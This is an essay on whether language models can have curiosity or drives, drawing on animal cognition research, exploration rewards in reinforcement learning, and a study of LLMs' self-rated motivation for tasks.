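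Species can also evolve similar traits separately, as birds and insects did with wings. Western scrub jays hide food and remember what they hid, where and when. Cuttlefish seem to remember similar details about what they have eaten, although their ancestors separated from those of birds more than 550 million years ago. *Methods in Comparative Cognition* suggests that both may have developed this ability because their food supplies are unreliable. The philosopher Paul Griffiths thinks such claims need more evidence than claims of common descent, since researchers rarely know what problems an animal's ancestors faced or what else constrained their development.

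Octopuses are only distantly related to people, so calling them curious for exploring Lego bricks already relies more on a similarity of problems than on kinship. A language model shares no biological ancestor with us, but it might face a similar problem. Nagel's account of why animals need curiosity helps identify when it would. AlphaZero, a chess program rewarded only for winning, learns a great deal without curiosity because it can see the whole board and a game takes only about 40 moves a side. An animal sees a small part of its surroundings and seldom comes across food, so it gains from finding things out before they are useful.

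The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is closer to the animal's situation. To get the first key, a player has to cross ladders and ropes and jump over a skull, and researchers estimated that random play would get it about once in 500,000 attempts. Programs with an added reward for curiosity do well at the game.

By this reasoning, learning to predict text should do little to make a model curious, because people choose what it reads and it gains nothing by wanting to read something else. Training an agent on long tasks with hidden information and rare rewards is different, because an inclination to look around could help it earn reward. So the argument from similar problems may apply to AI systems, but only to those whose training posed such a problem, and in those systems reward is again the likely source of the exploring.

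Shared ancestry also supported the guess that similar behaviour came from similar mechanisms. Facing similar problems doesn't support that guess, since birds and insects both fly but their wings are built differently. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings directly, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* recommends doing so alongside tests of behaviour. It also warns against dismissing a model's method merely because people use a different one.

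### Having read about curiosity

Butler's monkeys had never read about a monkey opening a window, whereas a language model has learned from stories about curious children, advice on how to seem interested, and probably summaries of Butler's experiments. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the general point that human drives enter a model's output through the texts people wrote, even if the model has no biological drives of its own.

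Animal researchers have faced a milder version of this difficulty. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was responding to cues that his owner gave without realising it. Researchers could solve the problem by removing the person who knew the answer, but they cannot do this with a language model, because the cues are in its weights.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (March 2026). They asked five models, all older than GPT-5, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 small tasks. The models gave consistent ratings when asked again. They rated explaining code high and counting from one to a billion low.

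In separate sessions, the experimenters offered a model pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and carry it out. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. Models also did somewhat better on tasks they had rated highly (a correlation of about 0.33), though another language model judged their performance.

Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence to some of the tasks. Models gave higher ratings to tasks that promised $1,000 for success and chose them more often, and they avoided tasks when the sentence described the effort as futile. For all but one of the models, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of gaining it. People often show the same asymmetry, but the models had no money to lose and no way to spend any, so the most likely explanation is that they had learned how people write about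 money.

A survey of 162 people supports the same conclusion. Some rated how motivated a typical person would be to do each of 60 tasks, and others rated how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated with both sets, at 0.47 for the person and 0.39 for the AI system, even though the two sets were practically unrelated to each other. For example, people expected an AI system to have little interest in volunteering at an animal shelter, but the models rated it highly, as a person might. Nahum and colleagues hypothesize that models pick up human motivation from ordinary writing and people's expectations of AI from later training, and they leave this for others to test.

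Searching the training data could help a little. If the data contains detailed accounts of a test, the model might be reproducing them, and an experimenter could avoid that by inventing a new test. Training a model on text without any curiosity in it would be a much stronger control, but it would require removing most fiction and a good deal of history, because text can describe curious behavior without using the word "curiosity".

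It is easier to look for behaviour that people's descriptions of curiosity don't predict. An experimenter could describe several passages to people and ask which one a curious reader would open. If the model chooses the same ones, imitation is enough to explain the result. But if it consistently prefers the passages that most improve its own predictions of related text, even where people would have picked others, the preference would be hard to explain as imitation, because human readers can't tell which passages those are.

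### Does a drive need a body?

Some researchers define motivation by what it does. Nahum and colleagues define it as the process that starts, guides and sustains goal-directed behaviour, so they can study it through ratings, choices and effort. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) requires a little more. A system must be able to rank what it perceives as better or worse for some goal and tend towards the better, but it needs no living body. The strongest argument for such definitions is that psychologists used drives without first locating them in the body. Hull's D was a term in a formula, and Warden defined a drive by the persistence of the behaviour.

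These definitions are too broad. A chess program would meet them, because it ranks positions and moves towards better ones. Computer scientists also speak of "basic AI drives", Stephen Omohundro's name for subgoals that almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system would tend to adopt. Drives in this sense are nearly the opposite of exploratory drives. A system adopts a subgoal to serve another goal, while an exploratory drive is supposed to need no further purpose.

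Heylighen takes the opposite view. He defines a drive as a living thing's urge to keep producing and repairing itself, an urge that exists because life can fail. A data centre needs electricity, but he argues that the supply plays no part in a language model's decisions, and that the model would simply stop if the power were cut. He concludes that language models have "acquired preferences", which come from people, and no inherent values. In the terms psychologists used for animals, the computers have something like a need, but the model has no corresponding drive.

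Nobody found a bodily lack that exploring relieves, even in animals, so if a drive must serve such a lack, Harlow was already using the word loosely when he applied it to monkeys. Heylighen, however, counts the brain systems behind curiosity among the mechanisms that evolution added to help organisms survive. On that view, a monkey's curiosity is part of its self-maintenance even when its body lacks nothing. That seems right, but it makes whether a subject has a drive depend on its origins, which no experiment on its present behaviour can reveal.

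Woodworth's account requires a body for a different reason. It starts from a living creature that is active without being driven. A language model has no such activity of its own to direct. Even if it ran continuously, that would be because its developers were running it.

Solms and colleagues think that language models have nothing at stake, since a wrong answer doesn't affect a model's survival, but that an artificial agent could have real needs. They report that even Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness depends on biology, accepts that a robot with a body to maintain could regulate itself non-biologically.

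They also argue that needs must be kept separate. Suppose an animal in a burning building is 8 out of 10 overheated and 8 out of 10 short of air, for a total need of 16 out of 20. If it tried only to lower the total, it could move away from the flames and still suffocate. This is a problem for calling a single score in an AI system a drive. It is less of a problem for Hull, because his D did not have to direct behaviour.

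Solms and colleagues mainly ask whether such an agent feels anything, and their proposed test resembles the saccharin experiments. An animal may return to a place where it received a drug with no nutritional value, which some researchers take as a sign that it enjoyed the drug. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would return to a place whose signals had once meant that a need was about to be met. But they concede that a program with a faulty sensor would do the same without feeling anything, so they would judge whether the agent feels by its mechanism rather than its behaviour. The test will therefore not persuade a critic who doubts that the mechanism produces feeling.

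Many people who test AI systems leave the question open. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, by two psychologists and a colleague who studies AI, starts from the premise that cognition can arise in systems built very differently, and asks experimenters to guard against crediting a machine with too much or too little cognition. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, takes principles for testing language models from research on animals. *What Makes a Question Curious?* does not claim that the curiosity it measures is an internal state.

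This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it is hard to maintain when interpreting one. Nahum and colleagues say they don't claim that motivation exists inside the models, yet they also call it an underlying mechanism that influences what models choose, and suggest that a model's reported motivation can explain why it made a choice. The ratings do predict the choices, but both may come from the same learned associations with tasks, in which case the rating explains the choice no better than one thermometer's reading explains another's. Brown would have asked what else changes when the supposed motivation does. That question matters here because the promise of money reliably raised the models' ratings but improved their work only in some cases.
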